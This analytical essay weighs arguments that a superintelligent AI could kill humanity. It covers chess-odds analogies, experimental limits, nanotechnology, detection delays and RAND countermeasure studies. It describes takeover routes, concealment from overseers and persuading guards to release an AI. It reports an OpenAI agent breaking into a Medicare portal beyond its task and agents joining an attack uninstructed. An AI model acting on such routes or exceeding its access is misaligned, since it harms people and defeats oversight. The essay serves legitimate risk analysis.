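Each route to extinction examined so far faces an obstacle, such as isolated villages that a disease never reaches or an AI's need for people to repair its machines. Many of those who expect AI to kill everyone are not reassured, because people have examined only the routes they can think of, and a much more intelligent opponent might find others.

The argument has four steps:

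1. A superintelligence would be far better than people at finding ways to reach a goal.
2. Some of those ways would be ones that people cannot foresee.
3. Nobody can block a route they have not foreseen, so blocking all the known ones would not make people safe.
4. Therefore people would lose to a superintelligence that set out to kill them, even if nobody can say how.

### Superpowers and chimpanzees

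Much of this reasoning goes back to the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who imagined an AI with "cognitive superpowers". Karnofsky's *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* summarizes the idea, saying that such an AI could design better AI, hack into software anywhere, manipulate people, make a fortune and develop powerful weapons cheaply. It would also plan well enough to avoid any attempt that people might detect and stop. But an AI can be better than people at something and still not be able to do it. A superintelligence would probably forecast the weather on a given day next year better than any meteorologist, but its forecast might still be useless.

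Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares put the conclusion most bluntly in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025) says they consider it easy to predict that people who build a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. Their chapter on the resulting conflict is called "We'd Lose", according to *Resources for Chapter 6* on the book's website. In September 2026, Soares told CNN that he worried less about an AI taking over existing nuclear weapons than about one that could start from almost nothing and make its own, or something more advanced, Scripps News reported.

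Even some critics of the book accept this part of its argument. In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, published in The Argument, a reviewer complains that Yudkowsky and Soares do too little to defend other assumptions, but agrees that a superintelligence could probably kill us. By superintelligence, the reviewer means an AI that can do anything any human has ever done, carries out long-term plans and has no particular wish for people to live happily.

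Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said in the AFP article that Prothom Alo published that chimpanzees probably couldn't give all the right answers if you asked them how humans could wipe them out. He suggested that an AI might likewise do something lethal that is beyond our understanding, such as removing the oxygen from the atmosphere.

The atmosphere contains about 1.2 million billion tonnes of oxygen, and burning fossil fuels uses up roughly 40 billion tonnes a year. At that rate, using up all the oxygen would take about 30,000 years. To remove it within a few years, an AI would need a process thousands of times larger than the world's fossil fuel industry. So an AI might use a method that nobody had thought of and still be subject to limits that people understand quite well. Chimpanzees don't know such limits, so they are in a worse position than we are.

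The history of other species gives mixed support to the argument. North America had billions of passenger pigeons in the early nineteenth century, but people hunted them and cut down their forests, and the last one died in 1914, though people had not intended to wipe them out. Large numbers are therefore not much protection. But people have been trying to get rid of rats for centuries and have succeeded only in limited areas. Humans breed much more slowly than rats, but they also live nearly everywhere and know how to hide.

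Richards, Agüera y Arcas and colleagues, four AI researchers writing in the magazine Noema, deny that superior intelligence decides extinctions. They cite the Late Devonian period, more than 350 million years ago, when the spread of plants is thought to have helped kill off three-quarters of all species. Many of those species were probably more intelligent than plants. The example shows that something without any intelligence can cause extinctions, but intelligence could still help an AI that was trying to cause one.

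### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares argue that one can be confident that people would lose without knowing how. On the book's website, *Isn't it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?* explains that they could easily predict that the chess program Stockfish would beat them, even though they could not predict its moves without playing at least as well as it does.

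Chess players can make such predictions because many different sequences of moves lead to a win, and the stronger player only has to find one. They also have a record of past results, which the Elo rating system turns into a forecast. If one player's rating is *d* points higher than the other's, the stronger player's expected score is

1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)),

where a win counts as 1 and a draw as one half. *Generalisation isn't actually that important* gives Stockfish a rating of about 3700 and the human record as 2882. The difference of 818 points implies an expected score of about 99%. The essay also shows that Stockfish misjudges some positions that strong human players understand, and yet it still wins. An AI might similarly defeat people without being better than them at everything.

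Such a forecast also depends on the stronger player having a position that can be won. Anyone who has learned noughts and crosses properly can draw against an opponent of any intelligence, and not even Stockfish can win with only a king. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence would start from a winning position against humanity, and there are no past results to consult. The chess comparison explains how someone could be confident of the result without knowing the method, but it isn't a reason to be confident in this case.

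### Chess without a knight or a queen

An AI in a conflict with humanity would probably start with far fewer physical resources than people have. Chess has a similar handicap, called playing at odds, in which the stronger player starts without some of their pieces.

Standard chess engines are not especially good at playing with missing pieces. One amateur rated around 1100, far below master level, won nine games out of ten against Stockfish when the engine started without its queen, but only about one game in 50 when it started without a rook.

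Several people outside the main project have adapted Leela, an open-source engine, to play at odds, and their versions do much better. The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, who runs and tunes them on his home computers, has published many of the results. Hikaru Nakamura, one of the world's best players, won only one of 16 games in which Leela started without a knight, according to *Finally, Hikaru vs LeelaKnightOdds match!* (2025). Kaufman reports in *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* that Nakamura later lost a match in which Leela started without a rook, and that he was surprised the larger handicap had not helped him more. Leela Chess Zero's *Fine tuning Lc0 network for odds games* (2024) reports a longer-format match against the grandmaster Aleksandr Lenderman.

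The slowest games took place in November 2025, when 19 players competed for prize money at a chess club in Israel. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* (2025) compares these games with Leela's results in blitz, where each player has a few minutes for the whole game. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a public challenge in which Leela gave up its queen for one of its opponent's knights. Kaufman offered $300 to the first strong player to win more than half the points, and only the grandmaster Jeffery Xiong did so.

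| Leela's handicap | Speed | Opponents | Games | Leela's share of the points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knight | Blitz | Nakamura | 16 | 87.5% |
| Knight | Blitz | Other players in the world's top 50 | 80 | 96% |
| Knight | 15 minutes each, plus 10 seconds a move | Lenderman | 18 | 83% |
| Rook | Blitz | Grandmasters in the world's top 50 | 59 | 75% |
| Rook | 90 minutes each, plus 30 seconds a move | Strong club players and masters, average rating 2166 | 31 | 71% |
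| Queen for a knight | Blitz | Xiong | 34 | 41% |

These results are evidence against the idea that a large material advantage makes people safe. For decades, chess players assumed that a master with an extra rook would beat any opponent in a slow game. In the Israeli games, people with an extra rook beat Leela only when they played almost perfectly. Every human winner scored at least 97% on an automatic measure of accuracy, while some players who scored 90% to 92% lost. Leela kept the positions complicated until its opponents made a mistake.

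But the results also show that enough extra pieces can offset superior skill. The Leela Chess Zero project estimates that in slow games a player rated about 2400 would break even against Leela with an extra rook, and one rated about 2600 with an extra knight. More time helps the human side a great deal. When giving rook odds, Leela played at the level of a 2909-rated player in blitz but only a 2321-rated player in slow games, where it still moved at blitz speed. Practice helps too, though humanity would not get a series of practice games against a superintelligence. Xiong lost on his first day and said that many earlier games against Leela at full queen odds had been useful.

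Nobody knows what the real-world equivalent of an extra queen would be. In chess, both players see the whole board, the rules never change, and neither can add new kinds of pieces. A superintelligence could invent new technology or bribe people on the other side, so a real conflict might favour it more than chess does. However, a chess player wins by trapping one king, while an AI would have to eliminate every human to cause extinction, including people in places it had never looked.

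### Waiting for experiments

An AI, like a person, can also lack the knowledge to use an advantage. It would have to get some of that knowledge from experiments, as Callahan argued using the Manhattan Project as an example. On the book's website, *Won't AIs be limited by their ability to design and run experiments?* accepts that even very fast thinkers must sometimes wait for results. It compares research to a three-hour shopping trip that includes two hours of travel on horseback. A car ten times as fast as the horse would cut the travel to 12 minutes, but the shopping would still take an hour, so the whole trip would be only 2.5 times as fast.

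In general, if a share *p* of the work becomes *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. With two-thirds of the time spent travelling, even instant travel would make the trip only three times as fast. If thinking takes up two-thirds of the time in a research project, a superintelligence that thought instantly would likewise finish only three times as fast, unless it also found a way to do fewer or faster experiments.

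Yudkowsky and Soares think a highly capable AI would find many ways to avoid slow tests. It might realise that existing observations already contained the answer, learn from a computer simulation instead of a physical test, or replace one slow, accurate test with many quick, rough ones run at once. If each quick test has ten times the random error of the slow one, the average of 100 of them is just as precise, because averaging divides random error by the square root of the number of tests. But averaging doesn't reduce an error that all the tests share, such as one caused by animals reacting to a drug differently from people.

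A designer could also skip the test by making a device that works whichever of their ten best guesses is correct. Yudkowsky and Soares point out that engineers gave GPS satellites two clocks, one that used Einstein's theory of relativity and one that did not. This method works when the right answer is among the guesses and one device can accommodate them all.

They also cite the Human Genome Project, which finished two years early and $300 million under budget because its researchers kept finding better methods, but still took 13 years. Some tests can't be rushed at all. An AI could try to simulate how a machine would wear over five years in the desert, but if the simulation was wrong, it would not find out for years.

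### What computers cannot work out in advance

Simulation would do away with many experiments if it were accurate enough. Physicists know the equation that governs the electrons in ordinary matter, so it might seem that a superintelligence could calculate the rest. The trouble is the size of the calculation. One sodium atom and one chlorine atom, the ingredients of table salt, have 28 electrons between them. To describe their joint state exactly on a coarse grid, with ten points in each of three directions for each electron, a computer would have to store

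10^(3 × 28) = 10^84

numbers, which is more than there are atoms in the observable universe.

Physicists therefore use approximations. With one of the more accurate methods, the computing time grows with the fourth power of the number of electrons, so a calculation that takes 100 minutes for 100 electrons would take nearly two years for 1,000. The answer can still be wrong by around 10% for some common materials. A superintelligence might find a much better approximation, but one may not exist for every problem.

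AI has already found a clever shortcut in biology. AlphaFold, a system from Google DeepMind, predicts the shapes of many proteins far better than earlier methods did, without solving the underlying equations. It learned from roughly 170,000 protein shapes that scientists had measured over about 50 years. AlphaFold is evidence that such shortcuts exist, and also that somebody may have to gather a lot of data before anyone can find them.

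Other systems are hard to predict because small errors grow. If the error in a weather forecast doubles every two days, measurements 1,000 times as precise would extend the useful forecast by only about 20 days, because ten doublings multiply the error by about 1,000. An AI could partly get around this by correcting its plan as it went, but it would then need sensors and machines in the right places for as long as the plan lasted, and people might notice them.

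Proofs that a task is impossible often cover only one of the methods an opponent could use. For example, there are about 3.7 million billion possible passwords of ten lower-case letters and digits. If somebody chose one at random, the available data would not reveal it, and no amount of intelligence would make a first guess likely to succeed. But an AI trying to get into the account could instead look for a fault in the software or trick the owner into revealing the password.

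### Whether extra intelligence keeps paying

Intelligence may also bring diminishing returns. The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of computer chips takes about 18 times as many researchers as it did in the early 1970s. *Are AI existential risks real*, a Brookings commentary from July 2025, argued that AI itself had reached diminishing returns, because larger models were bringing smaller improvements. That evidence looks much weaker now that models can complete software tasks many times longer than they could then. But a trend like this cannot show how far models will improve.

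*The Tale of the Top-Tier Intellect* makes fun of the idea that diminishing returns would keep a superintelligence close to our level. Its main character, a chess player called Mr. Humman, reasons that players learn the most important lessons early, so a more experienced player can only be slightly better than he is, yet he declines to bet that he could beat one.

Small advantages do add up, as in the parable. A player who avoids a serious mistake on 97% of moves has about a 30% chance of getting through 40 moves without one, while a player who does so on 99% of moves has a 67% chance. But this holds only while there are mistakes left to avoid. Two perfect players of noughts and crosses will always draw, and nobody knows how far people are from the best possible play in a conflict over the planet.

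Many forecasts assume that AI would become superintelligent by improving itself. A shortage of computing power may limit this, because researchers have to train and test models to find out which ideas work. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* argues that extra thinking can replace more of this testing than it can in other fields, and that there is a good chance the shortage would slow progress only in the late stages. If so, an AI could become much more intelligent without new chips, but it would still have to wait for physical experiments to run.

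### When one workable plan is enough

Yudkowsky and Soares could accept most of these limits and still expect people to lose, since an AI needs only one plan that works. Suppose that it has 20 separate plans, each with a 10% chance of success, and can try them all. The chance that at least one works is

1 − 0.9^20 ≈ 88%.

Any plans that people did not foresee would further raise the chance that at least one plan succeeds. A sceptic who shows that each plan will probably fail has therefore not shown that they will all fail.

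However, the calculation treats the plans as independent, and they may all depend on the same thing. Suppose every plan requires a way to find the last isolated communities, and there is only a 10% chance that one exists. Then the AI's overall chance of success can't be more than 10%, even if it has a thousand plans. The AI also might not get to try them all, because a failed attempt would warn people.

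The argument from a gap in intelligence is probably weakest in overlooking the needs that all routes to extinction share. Denying an AI one of these would protect against both known and unknown routes, whereas blocking known routes one at a time gives little protection against unknown ones. Even with a method that nobody has imagined, an AI would still have to kill or outlast the last few thousand people. Unless the method worked without further action from the AI, the AI would also have to keep its machines running in the meantime. RAND's conditions describe such shared needs, and people can examine them without knowing the AI's plan.

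Richards and colleagues similarly note that AI could do without people only if mining, shipping, power stations and chip factories all became fully automated. They call each major step towards this a checkpoint, where people would see the danger growing and could intervene. They consider extinction very unlikely, though they don't rule it out, and say there would be signs of it in advance. An AI could avoid the checkpoints if it found a technology that made factories and human workers unnecessary, and the best-known candidate is nanotechnology.

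### The dispute over nanotechnology

The engineer Eric Drexler has proposed "nanofactories" that would build objects by guiding individual molecules into place. GiveWell's *Risks from atomically precise manufacturing* describes a nanofactory that could fit on a desk and would follow a data file, as a 3D printer does. Yudkowsky has told a faster version for at least ten years. *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots* quotes his account, in which a superintelligence learns to predict protein structures, orders proteins from a laboratory by email, and uses them to make tiny machines, which then make better ones.

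As Turchin pointed out, machines that could copy themselves like this would remove the need for human labour. They could also spread to places that no robot would search. The main questions are whether such machines are possible and whether an AI could develop them quickly and secretly.

Life is good evidence that microscopic machines can copy themselves. *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, another page on the book's website, points out that algae are solar-powered factories about a thousandth of a millimetre wide. A cell of that size weighs about a trillionth of a gram. If it and its descendants doubled every day, they would weigh a million tonnes after about 80 days. Real algae don't cover the planet because they run out of nutrients and other organisms eat them. Algae also make only more algae, whereas a nanofactory would have to make whatever its owner wanted.

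In *For FAI*, a sceptic compares building such machines to making a chosen Lego structure by shaking a large bin of bricks while blindfolded. The sceptic grants that a superhuman intelligence might be able to do it but isn't sure it is possible at all. The comparison is a little unfair, because living cells supplement the shaking with enzymes, large molecules that hold smaller ones in the right position to react. But enzymes are soft and mostly work in water, and nobody has shown how to get from them to a hard, general-purpose machine.

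Yudkowsky's old story, in which an AI goes from predicting protein structure to building self-copying machines, has partly come true. AlphaFold made great progress on the first step in 2020 without being a superintelligence. No self-copying machines followed, which suggests that the later steps are much harder or at least need a different kind of knowledge. To build such machines, an AI would have to find out how thousands of new parts behave together, and the limits on simulation and experiment would apply to every generation of machines.

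*For FAI* also objects that nanotechnology is a "burdensome detail". An AI killing everyone with nanotechnology cannot be more probable than an AI killing everyone by some method, although the more detailed story may sound more convincing. This is a good objection to treating the story as a forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares can reply that the story is only an example and that their conclusion does not depend on it. But if nanotechnology is the only known way for an AI to do without people and reach the last survivors, doubts about it weaken the argument, because nobody has described another way.

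### Khlaaf's objection

Heidy Khlaaf thinks a claim without such descriptions isn't scientific. She told CNN that scientific claims have to be falsifiable, meaning that evidence could show them wrong, or they become like religious arguments. Scripps News also quotes Eric Xing, who calls the appeal to an unfathomable superintelligence "handwaving". He accepts this in casual conversation but thinks laws need a chain of physical evidence and measurable consequences.

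Khlaaf is right about the logic. No number of failed examples would disprove the claim that an AI could kill everyone by some method, since there could always be another method. A single convincing example, however, would disprove RAND's hypothesis that nobody can describe such a method. And no objection to a particular method can succeed if the answer is always that a superintelligence would think of something else.

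Yudkowsky and Soares distinguish between easy and hard predictions. On the book's website, *When is this worrisome sort of AI going to be developed?* gives the example of the physicist Leo Szilard, who foresaw nuclear chain reactions but could not have known when anyone would build a bomb. The example is a fair defence of predicting an event without giving a date, but a weaker defence of predicting one without explaining how it would happen, because Szilard described how a chain reaction would work and other physicists could test whether the right materials existed.

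The best answer to Khlaaf is that people can test parts of the argument, even though testing the whole would mean risking human extinction. If intelligence can make up for a lack of resources and experiments, more capable models should need fewer laboratory trials to produce a working drug or machine. They should also win more often from weaker positions in war games, which are closer to real conflict than chess. If models kept getting better at reasoning while these results hardly changed, the argument would be much weaker. Yudkowsky and Soares would help their case by saying in advance which results would change their minds.

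It is also reasonable to take precautions before a danger is certain. An aircraft manufacturer has to show that a new design is safe, without anyone else having to prove how it would crash. The same rule could apply to AI companies. But this rule only determines who must provide evidence and doesn't establish how likely extinction is, so Xing's demand is still fair to make of anyone who considers extinction highly probable.

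### Numbers instead of genius

Karnofsky's version of the argument, in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, is easier to examine because it does not require an AI with abilities beyond human understanding. It relies on his estimate that the computing power used to train the first human-level AI could then run several hundred million copies of it for a year. That would be over 1,000 times the number of people who work at Google and over 100 times the number in the American armed forces. Karnofsky assumes that this AI arrives around 2036 as a single system, and suggests that the copies could look for ways to run more copies on each computer.

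The hardware for such a population may almost exist already. An H100, the Nvidia chip that analysts often use as a unit of AI computing power, performs about 10^15 operations per second, enough to run ten of Karnofsky's copies at 10^14 each. At the start of 2026 the world had the equivalent of roughly 15 million H100s, which could run 150 million copies, or perhaps 50 million if the software used only a third of each chip's capacity. These chips belong to many companies and are already in use for other work, so no single AI could use them all unless it broke into most of the world's data centres.

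The number of copies that one company could run is much less certain. Karnofsky's figure of 10^30 operations for training would keep all 15 million chips busy for about two years. The largest training runs of 2025 used around 5 × 10^26, or 2,000 times less. If that much were enough for a human-level AI, the same calculation would give

5 × 10^26 ÷ 10^14 = 5 × 10^12 seconds,

which is about 160,000 copies working for a year. That is similar to the staff of Google, not 1,000 times larger. So if human-level AI turns out to be cheap to train, its maker might at first have far fewer copies than Karnofsky expected, although it could rent more computers.

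Nobody publishes a reliable count of the AI agents now at work. The number of people who use chatbots is a poor substitute, because one running copy can serve many users in turn. Karnofsky assumed that the AIs would coordinate, and the Hugging Face attack gives some evidence on this. About 700 agents joined the attack without being instructed to, but the population he imagined would be more than 400,000 times larger and would have to cooperate for much longer.

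Large numbers of AI copies are most useful when the work divides easily. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* compares the automation of AI research to replacing one family of researchers with a city the size of New York. That many researchers could read and write far more than a family, but they could not make cells grow faster and might have to share the same few laboratories. Copies of one model would also tend to have the same blind spots, so 300 million copies would not provide 300 million independent points of view.

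Karnofsky avoids Khlaaf's objection partly by giving up the claim that the AI would find methods beyond human imagination. Copies with human-level ability would mostly find the kinds of methods people can find, though they could search much more thoroughly than RAND's three researchers did. The obstacles people have already identified would then be a fairly good guide to what the copies would have to overcome, and blocking known routes would help much more than it would against a superintelligence.

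## Whether people could notice and stop it in time

People can block a route to extinction only if they notice that an AI is following it while they can still do something about it. A government that discovers a secret chemical plant ten years before it has made enough gas can close the plant. A government that discovers an engineered disease when its hospitals are already full can only try to limit the damage. Roughly,

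time to respond = length of the plan − time until somebody notices − time spent working out what is happening and agreeing what to do.

How long people have to stop a plan depends on when they notice and understand it, not just on how long the plan takes. They would have at least five months to stop a six-month plan if they noticed and understood it within the first month, but no time to stop a 20-year plan that stayed hidden for all 20 years.

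### Slow plans and hidden ones

The RAND researchers who studied extinction think a threat to the whole species would probably unfold slowly, giving people time to respond. That fits some of the routes to extinction, since heating the planet would take decades and building enough robots to search it for survivors might too.

Under RAND's conditions, the AI must be able to hide. Vermeer writes in Scientific American that it would have to conceal its actions "long enough for it to succeed", and in the heating scenario it would have to hide even their effects. An AI that fully did this would give no warning however slowly it worked, so a slow plan is reassuring only because the concealment has more chances to fail.

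Every route also ends in a stage that nobody could hide, because people would be dying. Whether that is too late to respond depends on the method. After a blackout, engineers could still try to restart the grid, and during an epidemic, remote communities could still isolate themselves. But if an AI released a huge store of greenhouse gases all at once, nobody knows a practical way to remove them from the air, even though scientists would detect them long before the worst heat arrived, possibly decades before.

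Noticing a danger doesn't guarantee a response either. In The Debrief's *Navigating Humanity's Greatest Challenge Yet*, Boudreaux fears that institutions will slowly weaken, and he compares this to climate change, which people have known about for decades but haven't stopped. If an AI already ruled, as in the Existential Risk Observatory's scenario, people could watch even a slow plan unfold without being able to interrupt it.

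One survey respondent in Imagining the Digital Future's *Mitigating the risk of extinction ought to be an overriding priority* thinks that AI will surpass human intelligence in about five years if nothing changes, and that extinction could then follow quickly or gradually.

### Three months to report one break-in

An Australian case shows how long ordinary organisations can take to notice what an AI has done and pass the news on. In June 2026 OpenAI asked an internal agent, which lacked the usual safeguards of its public models, to research medical spending. After failing to get non-public data from one Australian agency, the agent broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, the country's public health insurance, and retrieved non-public files. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events that followed, using almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that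 the government released in November. The dates below are in Canberra time, but most reports give the US date for the break-in, 18 June.

| Event | Date in 2026 | Days since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| The agent breaks into the portal | 19 June | |
| OpenAI's security team has recorded the incident | 12 August at the latest | 54 |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | 29 |
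| The prime minister's office learns of it | 19 September | 9 |

The first delay arose because neither OpenAI nor the Australian government noticed the incident. OpenAI found it only after the Hugging Face attack prompted a search of billions of earlier agent runs. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would look into why the government had not detected anything, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

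After that, people knew what had happened but were slow to say so. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), OpenAI wanted to finish its investigation before giving agencies a detailed account, and has since conceded that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner. OpenAI sent its warning to a public tip inbox that staff checked once a day. Services Australia did not contact OpenAI for details until 22 September.

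This was a minor incident. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had opened patient records, deleted anything or kept its access. People would presumably have moved faster if anyone had been hurt. But nothing suggests that the agent was trying to hide, and OpenAI had records of its actions. A developer would have no such records for an AI running on stolen computers.

OpenAI took about 12 weeks to tell the government. How dangerous such a delay is depends on how fast the threat grows. In 12 weeks, a hidden chemical industry would get through less than 1% of a 30-year schedule, but an outbreak that doubled every week would grow about 4,000-fold (2^12 = 4,096).

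### RAND's Robot Insurgency exercise

In the Medicare case, OpenAI could at least say whose agent was responsible. RAND has simulated a crisis in which nobody knows this at first. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs, beginning in spring 2025, of a two-hour exercise called Robot Insurgency. RAND designed it for 10 to 16 players, who act as the senior members of the US National Security Council and advise the president. The researchers count 50 participants, including 17 current or former government officials, and say most of the rest were analysts.

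In the first half, a cyberattack hits driverless cars, drones, robots, and water and power systems. It kills 26 people in Los Angeles and disrupts much of the country, while reports of similar attacks come in from around the world. The players don't know who is responsible. In the second half, set a week later, investigators have traced the attack to AI agents that nobody controls. The agents are spreading through the world's networks and taking over factories for unknown reasons.

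The players' advice depended mostly on whom they blamed. If China was responsible, they saw it as an act of war and wanted to move against China before it could act elsewhere, for instance around Taiwan. If terrorists were responsible, they wanted a broad coalition that included China. If an AI was responsible, they wanted China's help at once to lock down networks. The United States could hardly mobilise against China while working closely with it, so a wrong guess in the first week could ruin the response to a rogue AI. The players looked for steps that would make sense whoever was responsible, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised and protecting military communications.

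The players also found that they lacked plans. In all four runs they wanted to shut down the most dangerous machines, but did not know which ones those were or whether the government could switch them off. Companies own most of these machines, and many robots come from abroad. In one run, players pointed out that the AI would probably have compromised the telephone and data networks they needed to organise a response. In two runs, players discussed what to tell the public and could not agree whether citizens should smash suspect machines, since some might be needed for the recovery. Many thought that by the second half it might be "nearly impossible to respond effectively", as Smith and colleagues put it.

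An exercise like this is good at revealing what informed people would ask for and find missing, but it can't show how likely such an attack is or whether the missing plans would have worked. RAND wrote the scenario in advance, so the AI never reacted to what the players did, and the sense that it was too late came largely from a script in which the agents had already spread everywhere. The script made the players' task easier by revealing the true culprit after a week. The scenario ends with 26 known deaths, far short of extinction.

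Smith and colleagues plan to run the scenario again with better tools for the players, such as a way to trace the attack quickly. Comparing those runs with the first four would give more evidence about which preparations help, though only in a scenario that RAND wrote.

### Three last resorts

Some players in the second half wanted to strike back at the AI, even with electromagnetic pulse weapons. Vermeer, who helped write up the exercise, had heard such suggestions before. He told Vox (*How to kill a rogue AI*, 2026) that people "throw out these wild options as viable possibilities" without asking whether they would work. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025) examines three options that the United States might be able to carry out alone, quickly and worldwide.

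| Option | What it might achieve | Why it might fail | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear explosions in space, to create electromagnetic pulses | Damage to the electronics and power supplies an AI needs | Buildings shield equipment, and nobody can test the effect in advance | Wrecked power grids, and possibly a nuclear war |
| Shutting down the internet | Slower copying and less coordination between copies | Traffic can take many routes, and an AI might find its own | Severe disruption to payments, utilities and emergency services |
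| Specialised AI that attacks the rogue AI | Removal of the rogue AI, or less computing power for it | Nobody has built one, and the rogue AI might defeat it | Possible loss of control over the defender too |

Electromagnetic pulses from nuclear explosions are the worst of the three options. A single explosion would produce a strong pulse over only about 100,000 square kilometres, so it would take 50 to 100 explosions to cover the mainland United States and about 150 to cover a tenth of the world's land. A metal building without windows would weaken the pulse tenfold, and big data centres may be fairly well shielded, but the grid outside is more exposed. An AI with its own power and shielded machines might therefore survive better than people, who would face the kind of long blackout on which the disputed estimate of 90% deaths is based. Other nuclear powers might also mistake the explosions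 for the start of a war and fire back.

Vermeer considers several ways of shutting down the internet, including disrupting the system that directs its traffic and the directory that turns website names into numerical addresses. The directory looks like the easier target because 12 organisations run its main servers and nine of them are based in the United States, but an AI could bypass it by using the numerical addresses directly. Physically disconnecting everything is not feasible because there are more than 600 undersea cables in service or planned, over 1,000 places where networks connect, and many private links. Even a successful shutdown would only contain the AI, and people would then have to find and remove every copy without using the internet to organise the search.

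He thinks specialised AI is the most promising option, though also the most speculative. One kind would spread through computers and use up processing power that the rogue AI would otherwise use. Another would find the rogue AI and delete it. To succeed, this second kind might need as much independence as the rogue AI, and people might then lose control of it as well. But it could have whole data centres to itself, while the rogue AI would have to fight for stolen computers.

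Vermeer concludes that existing tools are unlikely to stop an AI that has already spread around the world. He deliberately chose a hard case in which the AI can survive without people, which no current system can do. He leaves out local measures, such as cutting the power to one data centre, which might well be enough at an earlier stage. These measures would also do less harm, so officials could use them on weaker evidence.

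His findings are therefore mainly an argument for acting early. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) makes the same argument about governments, calling for countries to build an "Off Switch", meaning the ability to halt dangerous AI work, before they need it. It regards every course without such a switch or an outright halt as unacceptably risky. In his essay for Scientific American, Vermeer rejects shutting AI development down, because people care about its benefits and extinction is highly uncertain. Someone could agree with him and still want the switch, since having one does not commit anybody to using it.

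### Whether other AI systems would defend people

The hunter AI is one version of a more general reply to fears of extinction, which is that many companies and governments will have advanced AI, so a system that attacked humanity would face others of similar ability. These other systems could trace its attacks, fix the flaws it used and help design vaccines. In all four runs of Robot Insurgency, at least some players thought that defending against AI attacks would require AI.

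Karnofsky argues in *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* that a balance of power protects people from one group that misuses AI, but not from AI systems that share aims different from ours and cooperate against us. In that case, having many rival systems would not protect us, because the outcome would depend on the combined strength of the AIs compared with that of humans. He also doubts that warning signs would be enough, since in revolutions and civil wars people can go from peace to fighting quite suddenly once they see a chance to win together.

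The weak point in his reply is the assumption that AIs would cooperate like this. Systems from rival companies might have different goals, and each would have to rely on the others to keep the plan secret and share the results. One of them might serve its own goals better by warning people. Copies of a single model would cooperate much more easily, and a few developers supply most of the AI that people use, so a fault in one popular model could turn a large share of the defending AIs into attackers. The agents that attacked Hugging Face worked together without being told to, but they all belonged to OpenAI, so the attack is little evidence that rival companies' systems would do the same.

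Even loyal AI systems would be more useful against some routes to extinction than others. They might keep a power grid running against constant attack, because that fight would be over computers. They could not undo the release of a disease that was already spreading, and a vaccine would still need factories and people to deliver it. The more of the grid, the laboratories and the armed forces people put under AI protection, the more they would lose if Karnofsky was right.

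### Making the world harder to attack

People could also protect power plants, laboratories and weapons well enough that an AI could not use them, even if nobody noticed it in time. A RAND paper on practical safeguards against a superintelligence proposes this. According to *Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a commentary on the Effective Altruism Forum, the paper's suggestions include disconnecting critical systems from networks, shielding them from radio signals, limiting how much data can pass in and out, and encrypting data.

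The commentary supports the aim because, unlike making one company's models safe, such defences would work against anyone's AI, including one that a terrorist group had obtained. But it questions the methods because human attackers have already beaten several of them. It also argues that repeated security reviews could take years, which would be too slow if AI improved quickly, and that no safeguard on existing equipment would stop an AI that invented a new kind of weapon.

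It finds the proposals on persuasion stronger. Yudkowsky once played an AI that tried to talk a human guard into letting it out, and he often succeeded, though some guards refused. RAND proposes requiring several people to agree, which helps only if they judge independently.

The commentary's example of a threat is an AI that kills 1% of humanity, about 83 million people, and frightens everyone else into submission. Preventing that would mean protecting an enormous number of systems in every country. Preventing extinction directly would require less, because the defences would only have to keep some communities alive. But survivors who had submitted would no longer control their defences, so the AI could dismantle them at any time.

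The commentary also raises the question of who would pay for all this when most leaders do not take extinction by AI seriously. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, gives a reason to pay that doesn't depend on extinction. He expects accidents with AI to become a normal part of life, because companies are adding unpredictable agents to systems already too complicated for anyone to foresee every failure. He cites a survey in which only one in five firms using AI said they had a mature way of governing autonomous agents. A country that recovers well from such accidents would keep more of AI's benefits, and might overtake one that developed the technology first.

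The players in Robot Insurgency found that they lacked much of what that country would need, such as backup communications and staff who can run a plant by hand. Responding to accidents is only partial practice for stopping an AI, however, because an AI could change its approach when people fix a fault.

Vermeer also suggests measures that would be worth taking even if AI posed no threat: fewer nuclear weapons, restrictions on the strongest greenhouse gases, and better pandemic surveillance. Based on RAND's findings, cutting nuclear arsenals would do the least to prevent extinction, because even today's arsenals would leave survivors. Surveillance may do the most, since it could give remote communities the kind of warning that saved American Samoa in 1918.

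## Motives, side effects and estimated odds

An AI that could kill everyone would be much less dangerous if it had no wish to do so. RAND's researchers think an AI would cause extinction only if that were its objective, and Vermeer writes in Scientific American that each of the scenarios his team studied would still be "immensely challenging to carry out". Others think an AI could kill everyone as a side effect of pursuing a completely different goal.

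### Whether extinction needs an intent to kill

According to The Sociable, RAND's study lists the objective of causing extinction among the minimum requirements for an AI to wipe out humanity. That makes sense for the methods RAND's team examined. A nuclear war can start by mistake and a disease can escape from a laboratory, but neither accident would involve a deliberate effort to kill every survivor. Heating the planet would affect everyone, but it would take hundreds of millions of tonnes of gases that no ordinary industry needs in such quantities.

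Critch and Tsimerman divide all possible cases by whether anyone intended to kill and, if so, who did. A case that fits several categories goes into the first of them on their list. They illustrate each category with a story.

| Who intends to kill | What happens in the story | The purpose behind it |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Machines take over farmland and people starve | Profit |
| States | Drone fleets with automatic rules for retaliation escalate border clashes into a world war | Defence |
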